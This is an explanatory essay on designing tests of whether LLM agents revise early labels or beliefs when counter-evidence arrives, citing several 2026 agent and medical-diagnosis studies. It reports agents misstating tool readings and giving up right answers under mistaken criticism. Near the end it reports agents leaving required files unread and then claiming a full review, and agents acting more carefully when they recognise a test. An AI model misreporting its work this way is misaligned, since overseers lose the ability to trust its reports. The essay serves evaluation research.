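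A program can check an agent's readings when they are text. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator, then reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls. This showed, for each numerical question, whether the agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it. Some values led to the right option if rounded but to a wrong one if truncated. In runs with such values where the agents had to open the simulator's output as files, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35. In a typical error, the agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". The agent misstated the reading, but nobody had suggested the wrong value beforehand, so the cause was careless handling of digits.

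Agents can also repeat a number correctly but leave out its uncertainty. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents overstated certainty in 20% of answers even when the wording made clear that a tool's output was an estimate.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In ten runs, an agent had misread or dropped an observation. These errors took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for invented facts. The count combines misread and dropped observations, an AI model classified the errors, and there were no successful runs for comparison.

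### Two agents with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical test, two agents each face 100 cases with a wrong first label and 100 with a right one. Each case has only two possible labels, and both agents always choose one.

| | Stubborn agent | Fickle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels revised | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong labels kept | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right labels kept | 96 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
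| Right labels dropped | 4 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 68% |

A test with only wrong first labels would make the fickle agent look more than twice as good as the other agent. The two agents would look identical if a developer reported only overall accuracy in the system card, the document that describes a new model's tests.

Suppose fresh copies of both agents get 80 of each 100 cases right. Compared with its fresh copy, the stubborn agent gets 40 fewer cases right when the label is wrong and 16 more when the label is right. The fickle agent gets 10 more right when the label is wrong and 34 fewer when the label is right, so it tends to move away from whatever label it has been given.

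Which agent is preferable depends on how often first labels are wrong in practice and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 100 of every 1,000 first labels are wrong, the stubborn agent ends up right 904 times and the fickle one 504 times. But suppose keeping a wrong label does ten times as much harm as dropping a right one. The stubborn agent keeps 60 wrong labels and drops 36 right ones, for a total harm of 636. The fickle agent keeps 10 wrong labels and drops 486 right ones, for a total of 586, so it does slightly less harm although it is wrong far more often.

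### The nearest existing tests

Feng and colleagues turned published medical reports into 1,050 cases with an average of 25.6 findings each and revealed the findings one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. They counted the evidence as sufficient once it ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, on average after 21.3 findings. A turning point can come earlier, because it only requires the evidence to favour the right label.

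The nine models tested this way answered too early in 15.8 to 99.1% of cases. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made this worse, and seven models then answered too early in at least 94% of cases. When the early answer was wrong, models still ranked the right diagnosis first in 49.2 to 78.4% of cases once they were given enough findings to make it.

That range comes from separate measurements of the models' beliefs, so it is not quite the share of errors that waiting would have corrected. Feng and colleagues also reran the cases that the models had answered early, and blocked any answer until the evidence was sufficient. Of these cases, 32.9 to 50.5% went from wrong to right, and 1.9 to 6.2% from right to wrong.

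In both experiments, however, they left the model's early diagnosis out of the conversation. The results therefore show the harm done by premature closure, but not whether a model would give up a diagnosis it could still see. They provide the fresh-agent half of a revision test, and repeating the blocked runs with the early diagnosis left in would provide the other half.

The low rate of change from right to wrong can also mislead. For Qwen3-8B it was 2.5% of all cases with an early answer, but only 10.4% of the early answers had been right, so blocking lost about a quarter of the right ones. A test should count the right labels an agent drops as a share of all the labels that were right at first, as in the invented test.

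*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models medical cases in parts under two conditions. In one, the question came first. The model was told to wait until it had enough information, but it could answer at any time and change its answer later. In the other, the parts came in the same order and the question came last. On 600 exam cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers in the question-first condition were right 76.5% of the time and its final answers 94.8%. When the question came last, it was right 95.0% of the time, so its early mistakes barely lowered its final accuracy.

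When the question came first, Med42-70B, an older model adapted for medicine, nearly always answered before seeing any of the case. Its first answers were right 38.5% of the time and its final answers 68.3%, compared with 79.0% when the question came last. Early commitment may explain this gap of about 11 points. But models that received the question first also had the possible answers throughout, and the experiment didn't control whether the first label was right.

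*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which group was behind a cyberattack and supplied more evidence over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same answer at every turn. The answer changed from wrong to right in seven runs and from right to wrong in two. The study did not include fresh agents that received all the evidence at once, so we can't tell how often models kept a wrong answer because they had already given it and how often they did not know the right one.

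*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often five Gemini models gave up a right answer after mistaken criticism. In one set of software reviews, they did so in 8.9 to 28.4% of cases. A checklist of claims and a rule for when to revise them reduced the rate to almost zero. An agent that rejected all criticism would also score zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the share of valid criticism the agent accepts.

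### Starting from a misleading instruction

In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a hundred children aged 7 to 10 five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher first told the children that each key opened the box of its own colour, but this rule was true only of the red box. The number on the key actually had to match the number of shapes on the box.

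In the simulations, a language model wrote possible rules as short programs, and a separate procedure chose which key to try and when to ask for a new rule. The language models always began with the colour rule, whereas 21 of the children tried something else first. Runs with GPT-5.2 could reach the true rule, but runs with DeepSeek V3.2 never did, even when the keys worked reliably and the model had a full description of the boxes. Because the procedure forced the models to keep revising, these results do not show whether they would revise on their own.

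Opening the boxes was poor evidence of having found the rule. Although 66% of the children opened all five, only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes. The simulations also sometimes opened every box using a mix of unrelated rules. A revision test should therefore end with a new problem where the early label and the right one lead to different answers.

### Agreeing on the turning point

The keys in this puzzle sometimes failed even in the right box, so the turning point depends on how reliable the child thinks they are. Suppose a child gives the teacher's colour rule odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If a right key works 70% of the time, a key will fail 30% of the time if the rule is right and every time if it is wrong. One failure reduces the odds to 2.7 to 1 and a second to 0.8 to 1, so the second is the turning point. If a right key works only half the time, the turning point is the fourth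 failure. A child who keeps trying colours after three failures may be stubborn, or may reasonably think that stiff locks often make the right key fail.

Testers can calculate the turning point exactly if they generate the evidence from known probabilities, as with the coin flips in *BayesBench* (2026). Realistic cases require judgement. Feng and colleagues kept a case only if three AI models agreed exactly on the point at which the evidence became sufficient, so their test favours cases with a clear answer. This and later checks left 1,810 of 7,472 usable questions. When people reviewed a sample of 200, their choices for each case typically differed by about one finding (a standard deviation of 0.84).

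Allowing a margin of two findings reduced the share of early answers from 36.6% to 21.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 99.1% to 96.0% for Qwen3-8B. Reporting results with and without such a margin shows which conclusions depend on the exact point chosen.

### Recognised tests and short tasks

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than it is in ordinary work. It helps to include cases where the first classification is right as well as cases where it is wrong, so that the agent gains nothing by distrusting every early statement. Testers should also vary where the counter-evidence appears and write new cases, since models may have seen published ones in training. Qin and colleagues could not rule out that models had already seen their puzzle.

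Most existing tests last from a few turns to a few dozen, while an agent investigating a real outage may take hundreds of steps and have its context compacted. Testers could insert 10, 100 or 500 steps of ordinary work between the label and the turning point, with some runs long enough to force compaction. If agents keep more wrong labels as the gap grows, short tests understate the problem. These runs would also show whether agents misstate more readings once the original output has left their context.

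### Stated beliefs and actions

A revision test should record both what the agent says and what it does, as Akke and colleagues did in their chemistry experiments, because either can change without the other. An agent may say that the certificate is probably to blame but keep searching the database logs, which would mislead a tester who relied only on statements. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents that noticed they were stuck typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble. A tester who relied only on actions would mistake this for a revision.

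An agent's own account of its work cannot replace the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

Agents may not state a belief unless the program requires it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that makes research agents record their confidence in each hypothesis and link every change to a piece of evidence. No hypothesis that started with a confidence above 0.7 was overturned. The agents may have held on to wrong hypotheses despite the evidence, or those hypotheses may all have been right. A test could distinguish the two by planting hypotheses that are known to be false and start with high confidence.
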